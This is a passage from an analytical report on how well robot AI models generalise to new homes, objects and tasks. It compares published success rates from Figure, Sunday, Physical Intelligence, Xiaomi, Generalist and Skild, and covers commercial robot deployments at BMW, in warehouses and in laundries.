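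The experiment is therefore good evidence that pretraining on human behaviour caused most of the improvement. It doesn't show that Index is better than other kinds of pretraining, because the second network had no pretraining. Helix 02 had started from a model trained on pictures and text, which is the usual practice. If Figure had tested a third network that started from such a model, the gain from Index might have looked smaller.

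*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a paper from the electronics company Xiaomi, describes a comparison of that kind. The team started with Qwen3-VL, an existing vision-language model, and pretrained it on up to 20,000 hours of recordings of people doing ordinary tasks with a handheld gripper, which resembles a robot's hand and records its own movements. They then trained the model on robot recordings and tested it on storing shoes, packing a bag, organising a table and tidying a sofa. All four chores were in the training data, but the places and the particular objects were new.

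The model succeeded 26% of the time without the gripper recordings, 53% with an eighth of them, and 75% with all of them. The last doubling of the data added only six points. A model with twice as many parameters reached 79%.

Sunday varied its pretraining data in a similar way and measured the results in two kinds of settings. In the table below, "familiar" settings are those represented in the later, task-specific stage of training. Each percentage is based on 50 attempts to fold laundry.

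| Share of pretraining data used | Success in familiar settings | Success in new settings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 14% |
| 12% | 100% | 90% |
| 25% | 100% | 92% |
| 50% | 100% | 96% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

Pretraining took the robot from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding in new settings. A company that tested only in its own rooms would have seen 96% in the first row and 100% in the last, and might have concluded that pretraining made little difference. The first row also shows that a high score in a familiar room is very weak evidence for Version 2.

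The exact figures are less certain than the pattern. In separate results, Sunday reports 75.6% for a model pretrained on an eighth of the data, chosen for quality, and 43.8% for one pretrained on an eighth chosen evenly. Both are well below the 90% in the table, so these tests were probably harder.

All three companies found that a robot does much better in unseen places after pretraining on a large, varied collection of human movement. They used different robots, chores and kinds of recording, so the shared result is more convincing than any single experiment. However, each company ran its own experiment and sells or plans to sell robots that depend on the method.

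### Why one robot scores 56% and another 99%

Much of the difference between Figure's result and Sunday's comes from what each company counted as one attempt. Figure's robot had to put away every toy in the room, while Memo had to fold one garment. If Figure's robot tidied 56% of rooms with 14 toys in each, it would be handling each toy correctly about 96% of the time. Memo, at 99.1% per garment, would finish a basket of 14 garments about 88% of the time. The 43-point gap between the published results would therefore shrink to 32 points if both companies counted whole chores, and to three points if both counted single objects. These estimates are rough because Figure's 56% is an average over three chores and the calculation assumes that failures are independent.

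Three points still matter. By this estimate, Figure's robot fails on an object between four and five times as often as Memo does.

The companies also define success differently. Sunday counted an attempt as a success if Memo folded the garment and added it to the stack without help. It rated the quality of the fold separately, out of five stars, and took off a star for each type of flaw, such as edges more than two inches out of line. Nearly all the folds earned four or five stars, but only 73.8% earned all five, so counting only flawless folds would have lowered Memo's success rate to about 73%. Figure included fold quality in its definition of success and allowed a towel's corners to be at most one inch apart, so some folds that Sunday counted would probably have failed under Figure's rules.

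The chores differ in difficulty. Memo worked on one chore, mostly beside a bed, with clothes that started in a pile or a basket. Clothes vary a lot, but the robot makes similar movements each time. Figure's humanoid had to walk around, look for toys and pull a duvet straight from both sides of a bed. It also had to keep its balance, whereas Memo has wheels.

Sunday and Figure also differed in how much work they put into each chore. Sunday describes running Memo, collecting the failures, training on them and running it again, a cycle it repeated for laundry until few failures remained. Figure was mainly measuring what pretraining adds, and says that Helix 2.5 needed half as much chore-specific data as Helix 02. If Figure spent a year improving towel folding alone, its score would probably rise considerably. But a household robot has to do dozens of chores, and Sunday hasn't shown how long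 it would take to bring each one up to the standard of laundry.

Of Sunday's 785 attempts, 312 were with T-shirts, 19 with blouses and seven with sleeveless tops. Giving all nine garment types equal weight would lower the headline figure only to 98.8%, but the small samples limit what a buyer can conclude about some garments. Memo folded 18 of the 19 blouses, so its true success rate for blouses could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 99%.

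Sunday also doesn't say how many homes it used. If it used 30 and the correlation between attempts in the same home was 0.2, the 785 attempts would give about as much information as 130 independent ones. The interval would then run from about 96% to 99.8%. That would still be excellent, but it wouldn't support the proposed 99% mark for unsupervised work.

Xiaomi's results lie between the other two and are harder to interpret. The score for storing shoes rose from 58% with the smallest model to 75% and then 92% with the largest. These percentages match 7, 9 and 11 successes in 12 trials. If there were only 12 trials per model, the plausible ranges would be 32% to 81% for the smallest model and 65% to 99% for the largest, which overlap. The steady rise over several models is better evidence than any single score.

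| | π0.5 | Helix 2.5 | ACT-2 (Memo's model) | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | April 2025 | September 2026 | July 2026 | July 2026 |
| New places | Three real homes, plus mock rooms | 30 rented homes | Homes, number not stated | New environments |
| Chores tested | Four | Three | One | Four |
| What the score measures | Share of points | Whole chores | Single garments | Successful attempts |
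| Result | Not comparable | 56% | 99.1% | 75% to 79% |
| Who scored it | The company | The company | The company | The company |

In all four tests, only the places and objects were new, because the robots had already learned the chores.

Some people in the industry go further and say that Helix 2.5 doesn't generalise at all, according to the headline of 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). If Figure's numbers are right, that claim is too strong, because a model that had only memorised its training rooms would not have finished more than half its chores in 30 others. The criticism would be stronger if it were about new chores, which Figure did not test.

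### Who has checked the results

No outside body has repeated any of these tests. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that Figure's numbers are the company's own and have not been through independent peer review. The newspaper and website reports about Helix 2.5 all draw on what Figure published, so their agreement adds no evidence. According to Market Business News, Figure itself warns that it has not solved general humanoid robotics.

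Outsiders can check some of the companies' results remotely. Sunday says it has published a video of every scored attempt, so anyone can count the failures. Two of its staff graded each fold, with the second reviewing the first one's decision. Figure published four hours of video, which probably leaves out most of its trials, so viewers can't calculate a success rate from it. Its 420 attempts would have to average 34 seconds each to fit into four hours, and the living-room video alone lasts about a minute and a half.

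Video can show whether a towel is folded, but not whether that towel, or one like it, was in the training data. The companies' statements don't fully settle this. Figure compared its test objects with the recordings of the three chores, but Infobae's account doesn't mention a comparison with Index, which is far larger. Sunday states that it used no data from the test homes or their clothes in the later stage of training or to choose the model, but doesn't say the same of pretraining. Any overlap between training and test objects probably makes little difference for towels and T-shirts, since one white towel is much like another. It would matter more for an awkward object, such as a folding pushchair.

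The strongest check would be for someone else to run the model. Xiaomi says it will release its code and trained model, which would let other laboratories test it in homes of their choosing. So far, Xiaomi's team has run the model itself on simulated benchmarks that other groups built. It reports a success rate of 32.1% on RoboCasa365's 16 held-out multi-step kitchen tasks, far above the 4.4% that led in March 2026, and 57.1% on multi-step tasks that were in the training data.

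A cheap first step towards an outside check would be for a university group to pick ten homes from a pool of volunteers, bring its own towels and watch each robot fold them. At three chores a home, this would give only 30 trials, which is too few to confirm a 90% success rate but enough to show whether a robot advertised at 99% succeeds only 70% of the time. A robot with a 70% success rate would complete 27 or more of the 30 chores in less than 1% of such tests.

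### Children, pets, stairs and breakages

Mistakes in most of the chores that companies have tested do little harm. Toys, towels and pillows don't shatter when a robot drops them, and a badly made bed doesn't hurt anyone. Physical Intelligence included plates and bowls, but it gave a point for each item in the sink and didn't penalize damage.

Gulf News lists what a robot in daily use would have to cope with, including children, pets, stairs, fragile things, hot appliances and people who behave unpredictably. Sunday's videos of Memo working beside a child show that such encounters can go well, but the company hasn't published a success rate for them or a count of the times Memo touched somebody.

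Even if nobody was hurt and nothing was broken in any of Figure's 420 trials, the true accident rate could still be as high as one in 140 chores, by the rule of three. At that rate, a household that gives its robot three chores a day would have an accident about every 47 days. To show that a robot doing three chores a day has fewer than one accident in ten years, a tester would need to run about 33,000 chores without an accident.

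Stairs are a separate problem, because a robot that can't climb them can only do chores on one floor. Memo and the robots that ran π0.5 have wheels. Figure's humanoid has legs, but none of its three chores required climbing stairs. A family in a two-storey house may have to carry its laundry down to the robot and back up once it's folded.

Nobody has published results for weeks of work in one home either. Figure averaged 14 trials per home, less than five days' work at three chores a day, and staff reset the room before each trial. In a lived-in home, a toy that the robot pushed under the sofa on Monday would still be there on Friday. Over weeks, the joints would also wear, the cameras would get dirty, and the alignment between camera and arm could slip, as it did in the OK-Robot trials. The battery would have to last through each chore.

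Sunday planned to start a trial of its Memo robot in family homes in autumn 2026. The trial could supply the missing evidence if the company publishes every failure, including those families fixed without reporting, and counts each time its own staff stepped in. The families will also choose what goes in the laundry basket, which may well include socks.

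## Tasks, tools and bodies the robot was not trained on

A robot that has learned only to fold clothes faces a new task when it finds socks in the basket, because socks need pairing. Version 3 of the claim covers unfamiliar tasks, from small steps like this one to much larger ones, and the judgement to choose them. By late 2026, robots could do some short new tasks from a single instruction, with success rates of 60% to 80% in Physical Intelligence's tests. For longer tasks, a person had to talk the robot through the steps or show it how to do the job. No developer had published a scored test of a robot's judgement in choosing tasks.

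### Combining parts of old tasks

Someone who has used drawers and ovens can usually load an air fryer on the first try. Roboticists call this *compositional generalisation*, which means doing a new task by combining parts learned in other tasks. Language models do it routinely. Ai and colleagues give the example of a model that can translate English into French and write in the data format JSON, and can therefore produce a French translation in JSON.

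Robots need this ability because nobody can record every task. A robot that knows 20 actions and 50 kinds of object could face up to 1,000 pairs of action and object, and up to a billion sequences of three such pairs. Many of these make no sense, such as folding a saucepan, but too many remain to record. If a model can combine actions and objects, its developers only have to cover the 20 actions and the 50 objects well. Those parts still have to be in the data. A robot that has never tightened a screw can't learn from opening drawers when to stop turning.

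RT-2, Google's vision-language-action model from 2023, completed a simple task that was partly new to it. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* describes how researchers put a can of Coca-Cola near some framed photographs and told the robot to move it to Taylor Swift. It did, although no robot recording had included her. Her face was the only new element, because the arm movement was familiar.

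Physical Intelligence's π0.7 is also meant to recombine movements, and variety in its training data seems to matter more than quantity. Ai and colleagues trained one version without the most varied 20% of their robot recordings and another without a random 20%. Both had the same amount of data, but the second did much better on short new tasks.

### Instructions in unseen kitchens and bedrooms

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. The 14 scenarios each had three to six instructions and involved tidying, opening furniture or wiping up a spill. π0.7 followed clearly more of the instructions than the company's two previous models.

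The score is the share of instructions followed. The share of scenarios completed is usually lower, because one missed step fails the whole scenario. A person also chose every step in advance, so the scenarios are better evidence of how the robot handles new places than of how it handles new tasks.

The team then wrote odd instructions for moving things on an office desk, such as asking for the object one would use to eat soup, or for the fruit on the largest plate. All the models did well with plain instructions such as "Pick up the spoon", which are closer to the wording in the training data. With the odd instructions, π0.7 did much better than the older models, and better still when it also had generated pictures of the goal.

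In the reversed table-clearing test, the robot had to put seven dishes and utensils in the bin and five pieces of rubbish in the dish tub. π0.7's good score is strong evidence that it was following the instruction, because its training data showed the opposite sorting. But a person told to throw the plates away would probably ask whether that was right. Version 3 allows the robot one question in such cases, whereas this test gave credit only for obeying.

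### Tasks done alone and tasks done with a coach

π0.7 performed some new tasks from a single instruction. It pressed down the plunger of a coffee press, scooped rice into a rice cooker, wiped a pair of headphones with a cloth and spun a desk fan, although the company had collected no robot data for any of these. Ai and colleagues put its success rates at 60% to 80% on unseen tasks and on tasks new to a particular robot. Its success rates on tasks in the training data often exceeded 90%.

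These tasks take one to three actions. If each step of a new chore succeeded 80% of the time, a five-step chore would succeed about a third of the time. The robot did struggle with longer tasks. When told only to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it made some false starts and finished only part of the job. It did much better with the step-by-step coaching described earlier.

| Help the robot had | Tasks | Result |
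|---|---|---|
| One instruction | Short tasks, such as wiping headphones | 60% to 80% success |
| One instruction | Loading an air fryer | Partly done, not finished |
| A person calling out each step | Loading and emptying an air fryer, toasting a bagel | Much better than the older models with the same coaching |
| No live help, after training on recorded coaching | The same three tasks, plus scooping rice and moving food from microwave to fridge | About as good as with live coaching |

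Only the first two rows show what the robot could do with an unfamiliar task on its own. The coach in the last row needs no skill at steering robot arms, and the robot works without help afterwards, so coaching may be an easy way to teach it a household's own appliances. But after the coaching, the task is no longer new to the network that chooses the steps.

Ai and colleagues scored the longer tasks by progress rather than completion. In the air-fryer test, the robot earned one point each for opening the fryer, picking up the potato, putting it in and closing the fryer, but none for setting the temperature or switching the machine on. The bagel test covered more of the task, because the robot had to turn the toaster's knob and serve the bagel on a plate from a cupboard.

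Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, says in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* that you can't just tell the robot, "Hey, go make me some toast", but that it usually works if someone walks the robot through the steps.

### From 5% to 95% by rewording

In the same article, Lucy Shi, a researcher at the company, describes an early air-fryer experiment that succeeded 5% of the time. The team spent about half an hour refining how it explained the task to the model, and the success rate rose to 95%. These figures come from an interview, not the paper, and Shi doesn't say how many attempts the team made.

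Luck is unlikely to explain such a large jump. The robot could probably make the right movements all along, and the first instruction did not bring them out. Shi blames the team's prompts for the early failures. But the team found the better wording by watching the robot fail at the same task it was then scored on, so the 95% depends partly on people who know the robot well. A householder with an unfamiliar appliance might start nearer to 5%. In a test of Version 3, someone who has never seen the robot attempt the task should write the instruction, and the tester should not change it afterwards.

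### The same skill on a different robot

Physical Intelligence recorded most of its laundry folding on a pair of small, light arms. Ai and colleagues then ran π0.7 on a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are much longer and heavier and for which they had no folding data. Small robots are cheaper and easier to steer, so transferring skills from them to industrial arms would avoid a lot of difficult recording.

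The robot had to change its technique. On the small arms, operators often tilted the gripper to trap the cloth against the table, but π0.7 brought the larger arms straight down. In another test, the small robot's operators held a shopping bag open with one arm and put shirts in with the other. π0.7 bagged the shirts with a single large arm, which could reach in from above.

For comparison, the company asked ten of its most experienced operators to fold a shirt by steering the UR5e. They averaged 375 hours of practice on various robots but had never folded a shirt on this one. They succeeded 80.6% of the time, and π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time. Each operator had three attempts, or 30 in all, but no whole number of successes out of 30 gives 80.6%, so the published count must be slightly off. With about 30 attempts, the plausible range for a rate of 80% is 63% to 90%. The two success rates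 are similar, but a test this small could easily have missed a difference of ten points.

The operators also had no warm-up and would probably have improved with an afternoon's practice. The shirts started flat on the table, which made the task much easier than starting with them in a basket.

π0.7's training data included recordings of the UR5e doing other tasks and of other robots folding shirts, but none of the UR5e folding shirts. The experiment doesn't show that π0.7 could control a type of robot absent from its data, or keep folding after one of the robot's joints jammed.

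### Checking that a task is new

Ai and colleagues write that it is "generally difficult for us to quantify how novel the test instructions are", and they have the same difficulty with tasks. They did not set out to collect data on the air fryer, but their dataset is so large that it may include related skills under another label or as part of another task.

They searched for air fryers and found two recordings of a robot closing one in a home, as well as some from the public DROID collection. BusinessGhana, however, reports only two relevant recordings in total, one of which shows a robot putting a plastic bottle into an air fryer. The paper adds that similar appliances appear in videos of people and in data from outside the company. It is therefore hard to say exactly what the model had been trained on, even for one unusual appliance.

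This problem weakens most claims that a robot has done a new task. Such claims usually rest on a developer's statement that it collected no data for the task, but data collected for other purposes may still include it. Generalist AI, another robot software company, had more than 500,000 hours of recordings by April 2026 (Li 2026, *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*). One person watching eight hours a day would need about 170 years to check them.

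Physical Intelligence lets its models learn from recordings of earlier robot tests, but as a precaution it left out recordings of generalisation tests. Ai and colleagues also argue that the distinction matters little in practice, because a model that remixes familiar skills still spares its developers from collecting data for every task, and remixing is what compositional generalisation means. That is reasonable for someone whose chores resemble the training data. But the claim about unfamiliar situations depends on how much a situation can differ from that data before the robot fails, and Shi says it is very hard to tell where the model will succeed or fail.

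Secret tasks would solve part of the problem. An outside body could write 1,000 chores, wait until the developer had handed over its finished model, and draw 30 at random for the test. If the developer had guessed 100 of the 1,000 and trained on them, only about three of those would be in the test. Buyers need the resulting estimate of how often the robot succeeds at chores people might ask for, some of which will happen to resemble its training data.

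Measuring how far the robot can go beyond its training data requires searching that data. After the test, an auditor could look for recordings similar to each chore, by image as well as by label, and report the success rate separately for chores with many close matches, a few and none. A robot that succeeds at 80% of chores with many matches and 10% of those with none depends on having seen something similar, while one that succeeds at 80% and 70% has a much more general ability.

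Companies are unlikely to publish recordings that cost them so much to make. They could still let an auditor search the recordings in confidence, or publish the closest matches for every test task, as Physical Intelligence did for the air fryer. If a model's only robot training data is DROID, anyone can already search those recordings, though not all the web pictures and text used to train the model's backbone.

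Until then, held-out benchmark tasks, such as the 16 in RoboCasa365, are the nearest substitute. But the thousands of hours of human activity used to pretrain a model such as Xiaomi's may include some of these "unseen" chores.

### Hard tasks learned from hours of data

The roboticist Benjie Holson proposed the public challenge tasks mentioned earlier, with bronze, silver and gold challenges in five categories. Physical Intelligence tried them in December 2025. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that the company's robots completed gold-medal tasks in three categories by going through a self-closing door, using a key and washing a greasy pan. In the other two, they completed the silver-medal tasks of turning a sock inside out and using a dog-waste bag.

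These tasks are much harder than wiping headphones, but the robots had practised them. With less than nine hours of fine-tuning data for most tasks, they succeeded in 52% of attempts on average and completed 72% of the work, counting partial progress. The company also fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model with no earlier robot training, which never succeeded and averaged 9% progress. The robots therefore needed broad robot training to learn the tasks from so little data, but they also needed the task data.

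Better software would not have won the robot the two missing gold medals, because its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and could not peel an orange without a tool, which the rules forbid. The company also eased some conditions, for example by letting the robot pick the key up from a table instead of taking it from a person. Harvey (2025) warns in *The Robot Olympics Are Here* that success on tasks like these can depend on the lighting or on a slightly wet sponge.

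Four months later, π0.7 could make a peanut butter sandwich, turn a shirt the right way out and get through the door without separate fine-tuning for each, but by then these tasks were in its training data. Physical Intelligence offers customers a similar route to new skills. In October 2026, it opened a service that lets developers upload recordings of their own task and fine-tune a model on them (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026).

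The amount of data a robot needs to learn a new task has fallen quickly. Generalist's GEN-1 needed roughly one hour of robot data per task, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026), and its successor has learned simple tasks from five minutes. Teaching a household robot 100 chores would take 900 hours of recording at nine hours each, 100 hours at one hour each, and a little over eight hours at five minutes each. This comparison overstates the improvement, because the newer models' tasks were easier than Holson's.

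### Learning from one example

That successor, GEN-1.5, came out in August 2026 and can also attempt a task after a single demonstration, with no further training. A person does the task with a pair of hand-held grippers, which takes 3 to 12 seconds. The model receives the recording along with the current camera images, and the robot tries the same task with the objects in new positions. eWeek's *Watch Once, Learn Fast* reports an average success rate of 59% over ten simple tasks. Ten rounds of training on five minutes of data raised it to 83%.

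IoT Tech News adds that the demonstration can come from a simulation or from a person using their bare hands in front of the robot's cameras. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* acknowledges that the tasks are simple and short.

A few seconds of film can't teach a robot how to grip or how hard to push. Li says the demonstration only indicates what to do now, and cites the company's description of it as a reminder of something the model can almost do already. Learning from one example therefore depends on the same hidden earlier training as π0.7's new tasks.

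Skild AI, which makes software for many types of robot, says its S1 model can learn much longer tasks, of up to ten minutes, from one video. It argues that competing systems mostly handle tasks that are short or already in their training data. eesel AI's *Skild AI S1* summarises Skild's main experiment, in which the company trained two models on the same 100,000 hours of data. One model received each task as a video and the other as a written instruction, and each task took four to eight minutes.

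| How the model received the task | Tasks in the training data | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One video | 96% | 66% |
| Written instruction | 89% | 9% |

The 9% from written instructions is the more relevant result for Version 3, in which a person gives a spoken instruction and no video. A video shows somebody doing the job, so the planning has already been done. Skild had a commercial reason to want a large gap between the models, and a rival might have got more than 9%. Still, the result fits Levine's remark about toast.

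The 66% probably overstates what S1 can do alone. The Rundown AI notes that Skild scores steps and includes help with recovery, so nobody outside the company knows how often the robot finished a whole job unaided. If S1 failed at random on a third of its steps, it would finish a ten-step job without help less than 2% of the time. If most of its failures fell on the same few jobs, it could finish close to 66% of jobs unaided. Outsiders can't check, because Skild released the model with "no weights, no API and no paper" (van Weelie, 2026, *Skild AI launches S1*).

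Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots* recommends viewing the past year's robot demonstrations, including GEN-1.5's, with strong skepticism, and says robot AI's abilities still seem very limited.

### Swapped tools and other surprises

Li describes a more surprising test of GEN-1.5. Researchers taught the robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana. The robot laid the banana sideways against the table and swept with it. When they gave it a dustpan, it pushed the blocks onto the pan with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl. The researchers had not taught it to do this task with either object. The banana is better evidence of improvisation, because a large collection of human activity probably includes people using dustpans. Li gives no success rate for either example.

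Robots have also become better at continuing after an interruption. Sunday says its Memo robot picks up clothes that have fallen on the floor and changes its plan when people disturb its work, without being explicitly instructed to do either. The company's 99.1% result includes Memo's own retries, so recovery works for laundry, but Sunday gives no separate success rate for disturbances.

In these cases the robot keeps its original goal. Version 3 also requires it to notice when the goal should change. If a cat is asleep on the laundry, the robot should leave the pile alone, and if a shirt is soaking wet, it should hang the shirt up or ask. None of the company tests described here includes the paired scenes proposed earlier to check for this.

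### Furniture and recipes

No developer has published a success rate for a mobile robot that can assemble, without help, an unseen model of flat-pack furniture in an unfamiliar home. The job combines most of the difficulties in this field. The robot would have to match drawings to parts, tell similar screws apart, hold panels in line and feel when a screw is tight. At 99% reliability per step, it would finish a 40-step wardrobe without a mistake about 67% of the time. A panel fitted back to front at step 5 might not cause trouble until step 30, and the robot would then have to trace the problem back to step 5 and undo everything since.

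Cooking an unseen recipe in an unfamiliar kitchen is also unproven. Physical Intelligence's air-fryer test ended when the robot closed the fryer, before any cooking began. A recipe may require the cook to judge when onions are soft, keep two pans going and turn down the heat before something burns. A person could coach the robot through these steps, but would have to stand in the kitchen and watch the pans.

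## What robots do in paid service, and why laboratory results fall short of it

Furniture assembly and cooking are also the two tasks that Rivière and Denain rated lowest of 14 in their February 2026 survey for Epoch AI. They found robots in full commercial service at only two of the tasks: picking varied items in warehouses and surveying under water. The warehouse robots handle thousands of kinds of objects, but in places that engineers arranged around them. The underwater robots go to unfamiliar places but touch nothing. By late 2026, no company had shown that a robot could handle unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar places as a paid service without regular human help.

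### Fourteen tasks on a five-level scale

For each task, Rivière and Denain looked for the robot that did it best, whatever its shape. They then assigned the task one of five levels based on the robot's reliability, speed, cost and ability to cope with new objects and places.

| Level | What it means | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have done only fragments of the task | Assembling flat-pack furniture; cooking simple meals |
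| Significant limits in the laboratory | Robots have shown single skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
| Validated in the laboratory | Robots have shown most of the skills, fairly reliably, in controlled conditions | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
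| Pilot | Robots do the task for real, in a limited area or role | Carrying a person through a large building; delivering food |
| Production | Robots do the task commercially, to the required quality and safety, and it pays | Picking items of varying weight and fragility; manoeuvring under water |

A task can stay at laboratory level because nobody uses the robot for it commercially. In an unedited video, Figure's humanoid sorted packages for an hour with a claimed accuracy of 95%, but Rivière and Denain knew of no warehouse that used it.

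The evidence for the two production ratings is partly indirect. The survey's figure for warehouse picking, above 99% reliability and possibly 99.9%, comes from interviews with roboticists. Makers of underwater robots publish no official reliability figures, so Rivière and Denain infer a rate well above 99% from how many years customers have kept using the machines. The inference is reasonable, but customers might also keep a robot that often needs rescuing if it still costs less than sending divers.

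Laundry has probably changed most since February. The survey's best result for varied clothes was Physical Intelligence's 95% for T-shirts and shorts and 75% for harder items such as jeans. In July, Sunday reached 99.1% across nine types of garment. Laundry's rating would rise to "pilot" once robots fold clothes for real households, which Sunday planned to try in autumn 2026. For tidying, Figure's test in 30 homes is much better evidence of how robots work in new places than the survey had, but its 56% success rate does not justify raising the rating.

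Inserting small objects may also deserve another look. The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026) describes robots that packed phones into cases more than 100 times in a row. However, these robots repeated a job they had trained for, while the survey's task requires new objects of a familiar kind, such as a key and lock that the robot has never handled.

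### New objects in a fixed warehouse

Amazon's Vulcan picks goods from storage pods and stows them in compartments. It adjusts its grip to suit a book or a bag of Skittles, works at close to human speed and requests human help in the rare cases it can't manage. Vulcan is an arm on a fixed base, with only a little movement sideways and up and down, so it isn't a mobile robot. It also works in a zone that people don't enter.

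Boston Dynamics' Stretch is a wheeled robot that unloads heavy cardboard boxes from containers onto conveyor belts, for example in Gap's warehouses, and seems to do it faster than people. Rivière and Denain estimate its price at $300,000 to $500,000. The boxes vary in weight, but the job is always the same, and an employee has to bring the robot to the right place before it can start.

A warehouse robot that makes 200 picks an hour would fail twice an hour at a 99% success rate and once every five hours at 99.9%. One person could probably look after many more robots at the higher success rate.

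Digit, a two-legged robot made by Agility Robotics, has moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic warehouse crates) for the logistics company GXO under a paid contract, according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)* (2026). New Market Pitch sells market research, and the total is hard to interpret without the number of robots, hours and failures. A person moving one tote a minute would move 100,000 in about 1,700 hours, a little under a year of full-time work.

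### Figure's robots at BMW

The most detailed public record of a humanoid at work comes from BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. In 2025, Figure 02 worked ten-hour shifts there from Monday to Friday and loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours. BMW Group and Figure both report these totals and say the work contributed to more than 30,000 cars. The robot placed three parts at a time on a fixture, to within 5 mm, and other robots welded them.

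Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* lists three targets: a cycle of 84 seconds, correct placement of all three parts in more than 99% of cycles, and no human interventions during a shift. It doesn't report whether the robot met them, but it gives totals of 90,000 parts and 1,250 hours. If every cycle used three parts, the robot completed 30,000 cycles at an average of 150 seconds each, compared with the target of 84. The robot may have spent the extra time waiting for the line, working more slowly at first or standing idle after faults.

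The accuracy target is also much weaker than the target for interventions. At 150 seconds per cycle, a ten-hour shift has 240 cycles, so a robot that loaded correctly in 99% of them would make two or three errors a shift. It would need an accuracy of about 99.96% to complete nine shifts in ten without an error.

Fortune (2025) reported that Figure's early work at BMW was more modest than the company had claimed. A BMW spokesperson told the magazine that a single Figure robot had practised outside production hours until some time in March 2025, then begun doing the same limited chore during live production. In February, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, had described a "fleet" of robots doing "end-to-end operations" for BMW.

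BMW chose the body shop because it was already highly automated, and other robots delivered nearly all the material. Market Business News reports that the company also put up extra safety barriers and partitions and improved the 5G signal. BMW found that movements trained in the laboratory transferred to shift work faster than it had expected. This success depended on a workplace that resembled the laboratory.

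BMW announced a harder job for the newer Figure 03 in June 2026. According to Torka, in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, components arrive unsorted in large containers, and the robot sorts them into a trolley in the order that assembly workers need them. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) explains that parts may shift, turn or partly cover one another, so the robot has to adjust each grasp. It must also step around while holding parts in both hands, and pull a heavy cart. The parts are in new positions each time, but the hall, trolley and job stay the same.

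Figure calls this a first demonstration and gives no success rate. BMW said in Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg* that it was validating the application and gathering experience, but gave no target for the number of robots. At its Leipzig plant, BMW is testing Hexagon's wheeled humanoid, AEON. Engineers assessed it on paper and in the laboratory before a first trial at the plant in December 2025. BMW planned another trial from April 2026 and the pilot itself from that summer.

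### Two hundred thousand towels

Dyna Robotics has some of the best evidence that a robot can fold things day after day for paying customers. Its robot folded more than 200,000 towels in three months at Monster Laundry, for ten commercial clients, and 99% passed the quality check. About 2,000 failed, which matters little in a laundry, where someone can refold a towel in seconds.

In an earlier test, a Dyna robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help. It had a 99.4% success rate and worked at about 60% of a person's speed. At that rate, the robot took about 100 seconds per napkin and a person would take about a minute. That seems slow for a person, so the 60% figure may be too high.

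The towels and napkins were uniform, which makes them easier to fold than household laundry. Dyna has also shown its robot folding in an office lobby, a car park and an exhibition hall, and handling clothes it hadn't encountered before. But these were demonstrations, and Rivière and Denain found no sign that it had folded new types of clothing.

| Robot | What is new from one attempt to the next | What stays the same | Published success rate |
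|---|---|---|---|
| Vulcan | The items and how they lie | The pods, the compartments and the work area | None; above 99%, according to interviews |
| Stretch | The weight of the boxes | The job, once a person has brought the robot into place | None; above 99%, according to interviews |
| Digit at GXO | No details published | The job of moving totes | None |
| Figure 02 at BMW | Small differences in position | The parts, the racks and the fixture | None; the target was above 99% |
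| Figure 03 at BMW | The positions of unsorted parts | The hall, the trolley and the job | None |
| Dyna at Monster Laundry | How each towel lies | The type of item and the workplace | 99% of towels accepted |

The closest thing to household work in varied buildings is the cleaning done by Loki Robotics' wheeled robots, which have worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months. One has taken a rubbish bag out of a building by lift. Loki reports that many unusual cases needed teleoperation. Rivière and Denain put the robot's speed at about a tenth of a person's.

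### NEO, a home robot with a person on call

NEO, a soft-bodied humanoid from 1X, costs $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription, and buyers can reserve one with a refundable $200 deposit. 1X (2026) reports that it sold its entire first year of production, more than 10,000 robots, within five days of the October 2025 launch. If each buyer has paid only the deposit, 1X has collected about $2 million from these orders, compared with about $200 million if every buyer completes the $20,000 purchase.

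1X had probably not begun delivering robots to customers by early November 2026. It started full production in April, but the first robots went to its own laboratory and to internal home tests. On 10 November, SMARTmania's Czech article *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* still described the first owners' experience in the future tense. 1X had promised deliveries in the United States during 2026, and elsewhere from 2027.

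There is little independent evidence about NEO. SMARTmania describes an early press trial in which the robot took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from a fridge, took two minutes to fold one garment, and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. Dr. Web's *1X NEO Humanoid* (2026) reports that in a Wall Street Journal test, which may have been the same trial, the robot could load a dishwasher but couldn't crack a walnut.

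In the trial that SMARTmania describes, a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled NEO's every movement, so the trial gives no evidence about NEO's software. The robot was slow and unsteady even with human judgement guiding it, which shows a limit of its body and the remote controls. Better software alone may not make it faster and steadier. Sunday's Memo, working without an operator, took about as long per garment as NEO.

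NEO should manage basic chores on its own when it reaches its first owners, and 1X plans to add more skills. 1X has initially blocked it from cooking. For chores NEO hasn't learned, owners can book a session in which a 1X employee in the United States steers it remotely. 1X calls this Expert Mode and uses the sessions to train its model.

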